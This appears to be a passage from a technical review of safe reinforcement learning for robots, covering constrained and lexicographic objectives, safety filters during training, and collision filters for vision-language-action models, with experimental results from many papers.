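*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general weakness. In one example, a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third place between them. If one place is worth more than the others, the robot has no reason to divide its time as required. If all are worth the same, staying in one area forever earns as much as meeting the requirement. So no fixed combination of rewards ensures the right behaviour.

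Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current λ as an extra input and keep updating λ while the robot works. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the highest possible reward. If the requirement is to limit collisions, however, the robot would become more careful only after it had collided too often.

Much research has tried to stabilize the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, adjusted it with rules borrowed from industrial controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach by estimating the disturbances that affect the cost, which reduced the oscillation further in simulation. *CSPO* (2026) instead scales each correction by how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy, so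 that training does not overshoot.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) limits how much the policy can change in one step. It estimates how small changes would affect the average reward and cost, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LPPG-RL* that this requires accurate cost estimates and a lot of computation.

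Tetteh and Fleming tested CPO and four other methods on simulated robots that navigate among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On the task where they compared all five, three methods earned a return (total reward) of about 25 but averaged a cost of 47 to 52, roughly twice the budget. CPO averaged a cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

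Further experiments used stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. As the constraints tightened, the robots stopped doing the task and the return fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes stayed far over budget. But when simulated walking and running robots had to obey a speed limit, several methods kept even the worst episodes within budget and still earned a high return.

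Tetteh and Fleming suggest that such control works when a robot can often be safe and successful in the same episode. On one running task, their method was safe in every test episode and its return stayed high. On a navigation task, only 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. The explanation is plausible, but the method worked only on walking and running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so another difference between these kinds of task could be responsible.

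Some researchers replace the single multiplier with one for each state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies this approach to self-driving cars. The ideal multiplier is zero in safe states, finite at the edge of safety and infinite where the car can no longer meet the constraint. The penalty then depends on the car's current state rather than its average record.

### What "safety first" means as a preference

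Shakerinava and colleagues asked which attitudes to risk a reward can represent, starting from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, or *axioms*, each outcome can be assigned a single number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

Completeness requires that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one they prefer. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

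A strict safety priority breaks the axiom of continuity. Most people would rather have the robot deliver a parcel than stand still, and rather have it stand still than hit someone. Continuity requires that at some risk of collision, attempting the delivery is exactly as good as standing still. If a delivery is worth 8 points and the collision penalty is 1,600, that risk is 0.5%. Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity between safe and unsafe outcomes with an axiom they call "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. There is then no break-even risk, so no single number can represent the preference.

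Melvin Hausner had earlier proved that without continuity, preferences can be represented by a list of numbers in lexicographic order, but his theorem did not give the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that with one kind of unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The first is the negative of the collision risk, and the second is the expected reward. The shortcut becomes (−0.02, 10), the detour (−0.005, 8) and standing still (0, 0). The result extends to robots that make a series of decisions, given a further axiom that past events do not affect preferences about the future.

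Shakerinava and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a robot with lexicographic priorities has a policy that is best from every starting state and never chooses at random. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have no such policy. They trace the difference to the axioms of expected utility theory. A lexicographic order violates only continuity, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) showed that a CMDP can also violate independence.

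For example, if the delivery robot has a 1% budget, always taking the detour is better than always taking the shortcut, which exceeds the budget. But if the robot already takes the detour on two thirds of its trips, the shortcut is better for the remaining third, because the average still meets the budget. The preference reverses even though both options were combined with the same detours. This is why the best policy chooses between the routes at random, which would be hard to justify to somebody the robot hits on the shortcut.

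Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a lexicographic order suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. They add that a single reward may be enough when engineers know the environment and it does not change.

### Training a robot to follow a strict order

The axioms do not provide a training method. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues introduced a family of algorithms and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Tercan and Prabhu examined methods that use thresholds to decide when a higher-priority objective is satisfied. They found that earlier methods could fail to reach the goal, and proposed fixes and a new algorithm.

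Qiu and colleagues avoid such thresholds. For each objective, their method computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters so that the objective improves fastest. Let gᵢ be the gradient of objective i and g_M that of the lowest-ranked objective. The method chooses the update d by solving

minimise ‖d − g_M‖² subject to gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every objective i.

The update is therefore as close as possible to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective without making any higher-priority one worse, at least for a small enough step. For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 2), the update is (0, 2). A barrier filter uses the same kind of projection to correct a motor command, but here it corrects a training step.

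Training can stall when the objectives' gradients conflict. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick at random how many of the top objectives to consider in each update, so some updates improve only those ranked highest.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table shows average scores from ten training runs. An obstacle score of zero means the robot stayed out of the obstacle.

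| Method | Obstacle score | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 0 | 427 |
| Qiu and colleagues, without random selection | −12 | 704 |
| Tercan and Prabhu | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues | −20 | 740 |

The other methods scored higher on the goal because they cut through the obstacle. When the experimenters added a second goal and swapped their ranks, the robot favoured whichever goal ranked higher.

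This test is easier than the three-route example because the robot can reach the goal without any contact. If every route carried some risk, the rule would keep a stationary robot where it is, since any training step towards the detour would increase the collision risk.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, then move forward, then save effort. It scored much higher for moving forward than a robot trained on the usual weighted sum (108 against 62) but slightly lower for staying upright (543 against 571), though the second difference is within the variation between runs. The strict order did not improve the objective it ranked highest, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to spending only part of the training on it.

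### Is one number enough?

The wider dispute is about the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended a related claim in 2021, arguing that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, and that even ordinary compromises may be impossible to represent with any weighted sum.

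The second problem appears if the detour earns only 2 points instead of 8. The robot then takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 500 and stands still if it is above 500, so no penalty makes it choose the detour. It still chooses the detour if the tolerated risk is 1% per route. A CMDP with an average risk budget of 1% doesn't have this effect, because the robot can take the shortcut on half its trips and stand still on the others, earning an average of 5 points, more than the detour's 2.

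Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a robot that keeps its objectives separate can adapt faster when priorities change. If a company lowers the acceptable risk after an accident, a robot that has learned about collisions and deliveries separately can switch to a suitable policy, while one trained only on their weighted sum may have to learn a new one.

Other researchers have questioned the hypothesis for different reasons. Csaba Szepesvári argued in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that engineers can often specify a problem most easily with several objectives, and that CMDPs do not generally reduce to a single reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues found simple tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. One such task requires a robot to act differently in two places but leaves open which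 action belongs where. They also provide efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct that reward.

Defenders of penalties can point to proofs that a large enough penalty works. According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), any penalty above some threshold makes the best policy avoid failure and still perform the task as well as any safe policy can. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) gives inequalities that the weights must satisfy for the policy with the highest return to solve the constrained problem. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the argument to policies trained to stay somewhat random. Such a policy may always have a small chance of failing, but a large enough penalty brings that chance below any chosen tolerance.

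Engineers may not have to choose the penalty by hand. *ROSARL* (2023) estimates a suitable penalty during training from the robot's predictions of future reward. In its experiments, this method produced safer policies than popular constraint-based methods.

These proofs mostly concern robots that can avoid failure entirely or almost entirely. For these robots, a large penalty and a strict order lead to the same behaviour, so the critics' objection makes little practical difference. The two sides disagree about cases like the three routes, where every useful action carries some risk. A very large penalty then makes the robot stand still, and only a moderate one makes it take the detour. Choosing a moderate penalty means deciding how much risk a delivery is worth.

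Few people always put safety first, since almost every journey involves some danger and they travel anyway. This favours a penalty or a tolerated risk over a strict order. For the delivery robot, a tolerated risk is better than a penalty, because a safety inspector can understand and question a risk limit of 1% per trip without knowing how many points a parcel earns.

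## Does a hard safety filter stop a robot from learning its task?

Engineers can also keep safety out of the reward by running a safety filter from the start of training. The robot learns by trial and error while the filter overrides every dangerous action. The reward then describes only the task, so nobody has to decide how to weigh collisions against completed deliveries.

Many researchers have suspected that a hard safety filter makes a robot worse at its task. The robot may explore too little because the filter blocks some of the actions it tries. It may come to rely on the filter, for example by driving at people at full speed and leaving the braking to the filter. It may also keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, and chatter along the edge of the safe set instead of making progress on its task.

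### What the best policy loses

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter, which changes only actions that would take the robot out of the safe set, does not reduce the best policy's performance. Their proof treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. In state s the policy proposes an action a, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the robot receives the reward and next state that result from φ(s, a). To the learning algorithm, this *filtered decision process* is an ordinary decision process in which every action is safe.

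Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and can stop in time only if its speed is at most 0.75 m/s. The policy may propose any speed from 0 to 2 m/s, and the filter reduces anything above 0.75 m/s to exactly 0.75 m/s. The policy can still get every safe speed by proposing it, so choosing among all proposals amounts to choosing among the safe speeds.

The rest of the proof extends this from one action to a long series of them. Let V(s) be the highest total reward the robot can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. In the filtered process,

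V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(next state)] },

where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over the possible next states. The filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, so V also satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)] }.

This is the equation for the best safe policy in the original problem. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so the best policy with the filter achieves the same return as the best safe policy. A nearly optimal policy with the filter is also nearly as good as the best safe policy.

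The theorem is relevant to deadlock because a policy trained with the filter in place, unlike a fixed controller, can learn from getting stuck. It earns less reward while stuck, so if the reward favours reaching the goal and a safe route around exists, the best policy takes that route.

A filtered robot should be compared with the best safe policy, which may earn far less reward than the best unrestricted one. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep to a speed limit. Without any safety measure, its return was 10,194 and it broke the limit on 98% of steps. With a filter, its return was 2,710. Two methods that put the limit into the reward had returns of 2,751 and 2,681, so nearly all of the loss came from the speed limit rather than the filter.

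The proof also assumes that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that the robot's dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and that the same filter keeps running after training. The hardest condition to meet is the perfect filter, because engineers must know the largest safe set. The argument still works for a more cautious filter, but the comparison is then with the best policy within that filter's narrower limits. For example, if the filter capped the robot's speed at 0.3 m/s, the robot could learn only the best way to drive at or below that speed.

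### A test on simulated cars

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed place without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall around it.

They could not compute a perfect filter because the car's observations had too many dimensions, 72 in one task and 40 in the other. Instead, they trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and built two filters from it. One used a network's estimate of whether the proposed action was safe. The other was a backup filter that used up to 100 steps of the fallback policy as its escape manoeuvre and a standstill as its backup set.

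The backup filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimisation or a standard learner whose episode ended whenever it broke a rule, neither of which used a filter. These counts cover the first 100,000 training steps on Goal and the first 150,000 on Circle.

On Goal, the filtered cars earned about the same return as the standard learner. On Circle, the car with the backup filter learned faster than the others and reached a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because driving fast around the circle often leads an untrained car into the wall. The filter prevented those attempts, so the car spent more of its training on useful driving. On Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter had less to prevent.

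These results contradict the idea that safety filters always hold learning back. However, the filter's fallback policy took two million steps to train, at least 13 times as many as the task, and the violation counts exclude that stage. The method therefore suits engineers who have a good simulator in which the robot can fail harmlessly. The results don't show that a robot can learn safely in the real world from the start.

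### When different proposals have the same result

Even a perfect filter can hide information that the learner needs. Suppose the robot near the wall is carrying a tray of drinks and its reward is −(v − 0.5)², where v is its actual speed in m/s, so it does best at 0.5 m/s.

| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reward | Reward with a penalty for intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 |
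| 0.75 m/s | 0.75 m/s | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m/s | −0.063 | −0.081 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s | −0.063 | −0.231 |
| 2 m/s | 0.75 m/s | −0.063 | −0.531 |

A policy that currently proposes 1.5 m/s might try 1.4 and 1.6 m/s during training. The filter replaces both with the same safe action, so they earn the same reward and give no indication of which is better. Without the filter, the slower proposal would earn more, and training would gradually lower the speed to 0.5 m/s, though the robot might hit the wall first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *action aliasing* for this loss of information, which occurs when a filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action.

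The example is consistent with the theorem because the best proposal, 0.5 m/s, earns exactly as much as the best safe action. But the reward is flat for proposals above 0.75 m/s, so a learner that improves by following the slope cannot leave that plateau. The theorem describes the best performance the robot could reach, and aliasing affects whether training reaches it. Oh and colleagues also prove that a training method that converges on ordinary decision processes converges on filtered ones, provided its usual conditions still hold behind the filter, such as trying the relevant actions often enough. A learner that never leaves the plateau does not try those actions often enough.

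Aliasing does no harm in this example if the task rewards speed, because every proposal on the plateau produces the highest safe speed, which is then the best one.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Many robots learn with two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the long-run return of each action. Training adjusts the actor to raise this estimate. Engineers can connect a safety filter to this pair in two ways.

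If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the actor's proposed speeds. All proposals above 0.75 m/s are equally good, so a perfect critic's estimate would be flat there. A real critic's estimate is imperfect and may still have a slope, which can happen to lead the actor out of the flat region.

If the filter is part of the policy, it acts as the last layer of the actor. The critic evaluates only executed actions, so its estimate need not be flat. But the training algorithm must also calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. When the proposed speed is above 0.75 m/s, a small change has no effect on the executed action, so the training signal is zero however accurate the critic is.

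Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some methods that choose actions partly at random and use a critic that evaluates only states, every training update is also the same. For methods with a deterministic actor, they expected the filter to impair learning more when it was inside the policy, and tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, keeping a quadrotor drone in place, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump.

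The table shows average returns for a deterministic method. Values closer to zero are better. The third and fifth columns show the best result among several settings of the remedies described below.

| Task | Filter in environment | With remedy | Filter in policy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
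| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter inside the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other arrangement. The comparison favours it somewhat, since it had two remedies with four settings each and the other arrangement had only one, also with four settings. It also needed roughly 3 to 12 times the computation.

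### Charging the robot for interventions

The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is an *intervention penalty*. The training software subtracts

w ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

from the reward, where w is a weight. The penalty is zero if the filter leaves the proposal unchanged and grows with the size of the correction. The last column of the tray example uses w = 0.3. The plateau now slopes, so a policy that proposes 1.5 m/s learns to propose less. Once it gets below 0.75 m/s, the ordinary reward takes it the rest of the way to 0.5.

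Markgraf and colleagues compared two remedies for use when the filter is inside the policy. One adds a training term that pulls each overridden proposal towards the action the filter executed. The other trains a second critic to predict how much future intervention a proposal will cause. The second critic did better on three tasks. The first, simpler remedy did better on the navigation task, where the best actions lie on the edge of what the filter permits.

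*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that aliasing can be severe even with the filter in the environment. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, 4 of 10 training runs learned nothing, with returns between 8 and 32 compared with about 136 for the others. In a stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the possible proposals into a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. An intervention penalty with a weight of 0.3 rescued all four stalled runs and did not affect the healthy ones. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partially.

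In theory, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because the best policy can propose its safe actions directly and never incur it. In practice, the results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. When Markgraf and colleagues trained the pendulum with a method that chooses actions at random, a weight of 0.5 improved the average return from −177 to −25 and cut the filter's interventions from 170 per episode to fewer than one. A weight of 2 brought the return back down to −156. On the navigation task, a weight of 1 worsened the return from −19 to −50 and increased interventions from 57 to 100 per episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety.

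An intervention penalty therefore needs tuning, as a collision penalty does. Tuning it badly is less serious, because the robot may do its job poorly but the filter still prevents collisions.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested the penalty on a real palm-sized drone, a Crazyflie, that learned to fly a figure of eight. The better of two versions trained in the standard way averaged a return of 312 and broke a constraint 14% of the time during training. With the filter and a penalty weight of 1, the return was 316 and the violation rate 6%. A weight of 10 reduced violations to 3% and made the drone's commands smoother, but lowered the return to 306. With only five trials per setting, the differences in return are too small to show that the filter helps, but they don't suggest that it stops the drone from learning its task.

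### Complex robots and imperfect filters

The theorem's perfect filter is not achievable for a humanoid. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a network as the filter for a 29-joint Unitree G1, and trained the task policy with the filter in place, using only the task reward. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of protected areas that stood for people. It stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated trials and kept 97% of the return of a policy without a filter, which stayed out in only 80% of trials. A simpler barrier filter, added to the unfiltered policy after training, was equally safe at its best setting but kept only 90% of the return.

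The filter reduced task performance more when something pushed the robot hard. The filtered robot stayed out of the protected area in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without a filter, but its return fell from 123 to 80. It sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, as a strict priority on protecting people requires.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues also tested their method on a problem whose best safe policy can be calculated exactly. A point moved by controlling its acceleration had to stay within one metre of the origin, although the reward was highest two metres away. The learned policy's return was within 0.6% of the optimum. On a car-circling task, the return was 19.2 when the policy trained with the filter and 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. The theorem explains why such results are possible, but, as *FAITH* acknowledges, it gives no guarantee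 for a filter that is only approximately right.

A filter can be too cautious. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, start with a robot that has no existing model of its dynamics. Their software learns a model from some initial data and trains a filter to avoid both failures and situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the robot collects more data, the model becomes reliable in more situations and the filter lets the robot do more.

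In a simulated task where a cart had to carry its balanced pole to a distant goal, the learner with a safety filter failed at most once per run. On this task and on a walking robot, failures were at least a hundred times rarer than with the other methods, but a learner without any safety measures earned more on both. The cart improved steadily as its filter loosened, whereas the walking robot stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not expand the known region efficiently with many state variables. The worry about exploration is justified here, because the robot cannot learn from places that its filter does not yet treat as safe.

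Other filters permit too much. In one task from the Koopman study, a robot ran along a corridor and had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter accounted for only one step ahead, so it could not plan the turn. With the filter, the robot left the corridor in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for a robot trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no filter.

A filter also can't enforce a limit that its designers left out. While following a path, the study's three-dimensional quadrotor never broke the rules in its filter, but it broke other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, on 12.6% of steps. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for all the limits reduced these violations to zero, and the return fell from 213 to 204. Designers can therefore use a filter for the rules they can write as barriers and let the robot learn the rest from a penalty.

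### Taking the filter away after training

A filter needs computing time and good estimates of the robot's state, so some engineers would like to remove it once the robot has learned. The theorem does not justify this. If the robot near the wall gets more reward for driving faster, 0.75 m/s and 2 m/s are equally good proposals with the filter in place. A policy that proposes 2 m/s may therefore be optimal with the filter, but it drives into the wall once the filter is removed. An intervention penalty makes 0.75 m/s the better proposal, which is why researchers introduced it.

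The Koopman study measured what happens when the filter is switched off. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the robot broke a rule the filter was meant to enforce. The filtered robots had trained with an intervention penalty.

| Task | Never had a filter | Filter on | Filter switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart, balancing | 32.4% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Pole on cart, following a path | 58.0% | 0% | 15.3% |
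| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 39.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The quadrotors had learned to follow the rules with almost no help from the filter. The balancing cart had learned hardly any caution, and with its filter off it was about as unsafe as one that had never had a filter. HalfCheetah also depended on its filter, breaking its speed limit in 28% of episodes with the filter on and 84% with it off. Robots trained the same way thus differed widely in how much they relied on the filter, so engineers would have to test each one.

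Some humanoids already run without the safety filter they trained with. *CBF-RL* (2025) addresses the concern that a policy trained with a filter may never learn the safety rule itself. It combines a filter during training with a reward for proposing safe actions, and a humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a filter. *HULK* (2026) uses the same approach for humanoids that push and pull heavy things. Its reward for needing little correction levels off, so a correction of one radian (57 degrees) loses almost as much reward as any larger one. Engineers remove both the filter and this reward before deployment. The filter was only approximate even in training, and without it the robot relies on what it learned, with no guarantee of staying in the safe set.

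## What happens when a safety filter corrects a robot run by a vision-language-action model?

The robots in the previous section learned by trial and error, so a filter could correct them from the first attempt. Most *vision-language-action (VLA) models* learn by imitation instead, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains. A VLA model is a large network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into a robot's movements. People steer robots through many tasks, and training makes the network reproduce the recorded movements. Engineers who want a filter typically add it after this training, which included no corrections.

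The model uses the latest images to plan a short part of the task at a time. It produces an *action chunk*, a short series of commands that each shift and turn the robot's hand slightly and open or close the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the model then computes the next one from new images. Most of the tests below use π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its version for simulated tabletop tasks produces ten commands at a time, or half a second of movement at twenty commands per second.

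Nothing in this process checks for collisions. If people recorded the training movements on a clear table, the network has no examples of reaching around a bottle. A warning in the instruction may not help either. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), π0.5 was instructed not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

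### SafeLIBERO and AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark called SafeLIBERO to measure such collisions. It takes 16 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, in which the arm rarely hits anything by accident, and adds everyday objects as obstacles. The tasks form four suites. Spatial varies where an object starts, Object varies which object the robot must move, Goal varies where the object must go, and Long requires two placements in a row. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target, and at Level II it blocks the arm's path. Each task runs 50 times at each level, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

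Collision avoidance is the share of episodes without a collision, and task success is the share in which the robot finishes the task in time. A collision does not end the episode, so a robot can knock over a bottle and still succeed. Later papers therefore add a stricter measure, success without collision.

The same paper introduced AEGIS, a filter that engineers can attach to a VLA model without retraining it. A second network, which answers questions about images, identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates this object with depth cameras and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. A control barrier function (CBF) then limits how fast the gap between the two ellipsoids may close. This step takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command. AEGIS must not treat the target as an obstacle, because the robot could then never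 pick it up.

The table shows the results for π0.5 without and with AEGIS.

| Suite | Collision avoidance | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

On average, the filter improved both safety and success, because collisions had been causing failures. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target, or got caught on one. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports an extreme case in one Object task at Level I. The unfiltered model collided in every episode and never succeeded, whereas with AEGIS it succeeded in 74% of episodes.

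Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the software has identified and enclosed it correctly. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, mainly because the software picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter protects only the hand, so the rest of the arm can hit things. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that a single ellipsoid around a hollow or curved object also covers free space, which can leave the robot with too few permitted movements.

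A filter that keeps its ellipsoid where the obstacle was at the start is of little use if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such a filter with one that tracks every object. The tracking filter reads the robot's current target from the internal signals of π0.5 and treats everything else as an obstacle. The table gives average success without collision over the four suites.

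| Filter | Obstacle near target | Obstacle on path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 63.1% | 55.6% | 25.5% |
| Tracked objects | 59.9% | 53.8% | 55.8% |

### When the arm leaves its learned path

On the Long suite, AEGIS reduced task success by eight percentage points. Hu and colleagues describe how a filter can cause such failures. It may lift the robot's hand over an obstacle to a height that rarely occurs in the training data. This avoids the collision, but the model may then behave erratically and never return to the task.

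Suppose that in all the demonstrations the hand travels about 10 cm above the table, and the filter raises it to 30 cm to clear a carton. The next images show the table from an unfamiliar angle, so the model's next chunk of actions may be poor. It may move the hand even further from the positions in the demonstrations, and the filter does not correct this because nothing is in danger. In the Long tasks, the robot has to pass obstacles several times, so it has more chances to drift this way.

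In the deadlocks described earlier, the controller keeps commanding a sensible movement that the filter blocks. Here the model no longer outputs sensible movements, even if the filter has stopped intervening.

*SafeDojo* (2026) shows how much a filter's corrections can reduce task success with a different model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. At Level I, AEGIS raised the model's collision avoidance from 63.9% to 81.5%, but task success fell from 52.1% to 32.4% and success without collision fell from 39.0% to 28.5%. A likely reason is that this model already avoided most collisions, so the filter could save fewer tasks from them, while its corrections still pushed the arm off its path.

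*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by changing the training data. People demonstrate the task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, instead of recording the same direct movement many times. If they know what obstacles to expect, they can also record paths over and around them. The total number of demonstrations stays the same, and the filter is still responsible for safety.

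The argument compares three distributions of states: those in the ordinary demonstrations (p₀), those in the varied ones (p_v), and those the robot visits when a filter corrects it (p_S). If p_v is closer to p_S than p₀ is, then any mixture of p₀ and p_v is also closer to p_S than p₀ alone. Engineers cannot check this condition in advance because they don't know p_S. The proof also treats p_S as fixed, although the robot will visit different states after the model is retrained.

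On a real robot arm with obstacles in its way, Huang and colleagues' method reached up to 90% success without collision, compared with 0% for the nominal policies. For both VLA models they tested, it also did better than training on ordinary demonstrations. Braking along the learned path is another option that keeps the arm in familiar states, but they note that it can't get the arm past an obstacle that blocks the path.

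### Guiding the arm round the obstacle

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives the filter a route. The software adds up the movements in the current chunk to predict the hand's path. If the path runs into the obstacle's ellipsoid, the software proposes a route on each side, left and right. Each route has three waypoints: an entry, an exit, and a point where the hand rejoins its original path. The software favours routes that keep clear of the obstacle and make progress, and penalises long detours and large departures from the model's path.

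The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² + βλ‖u_xyz − u_route‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

Here u_VLA is the model's command, u_xyz is the part of the command u that shifts the hand, and u_route points towards the next waypoint. The formula above omits the weights that the first term gives to the components of the command. The switch β is 1 while the path is blocked and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The command can therefore deviate from the route, but it must satisfy the barrier condition.

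Suppose the point robot from the earlier examples is at (−2, 0), with a disc of radius 1 m ahead and α = 1. The plain filter cuts its velocity from (2, 0) to (0.75, 0), and the robot eventually stops at the disc. Now suppose the waypoint corresponds to a velocity of (1, 1.5), and λ is 1. Without the barrier condition, the best compromise between (2, 0) and (1, 1.5) would be (1.5, 0.75). The condition limits the first component to 0.75, so the robot moves at (0.75, 0.75) and starts to go round the disc.

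On SafeLIBERO, the route guidance raised average collision avoidance from AEGIS's 64.69% to 69.06%, task success from 62.81% to 65.00%, and success without collision from 47.19% to 49.69%. Each task had ten episodes at each level, for 80 episodes per suite and 320 in total, so the number of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 151 to 159.

A gap of eight episodes could easily be chance. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 5-point loss to a 10-point gain. Reliably detecting a 2.5-point gain would take roughly 6,000 episodes per method.

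The results for individual suites are also mixed. Success without collision rose from 33 to 44 of 80 episodes on Object, fell from 59 to 54 on Goal, and changed by one episode on each of the other two. The strongest evidence for the method is that collision avoidance on Object rose from 45 to 61 episodes. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but this was the largest of a dozen. The method is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that it improves success without collision overall.

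### Building the constraint into the movement

English and colleagues apply the constraint while the model is still generating its chunk. π0.5 uses *flow matching*, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a smooth series of commands in about ten steps. After each step, the software predicts where the hand would go and checks the clearance Bⱼ at each future position j:

Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)Bⱼ₋₁.

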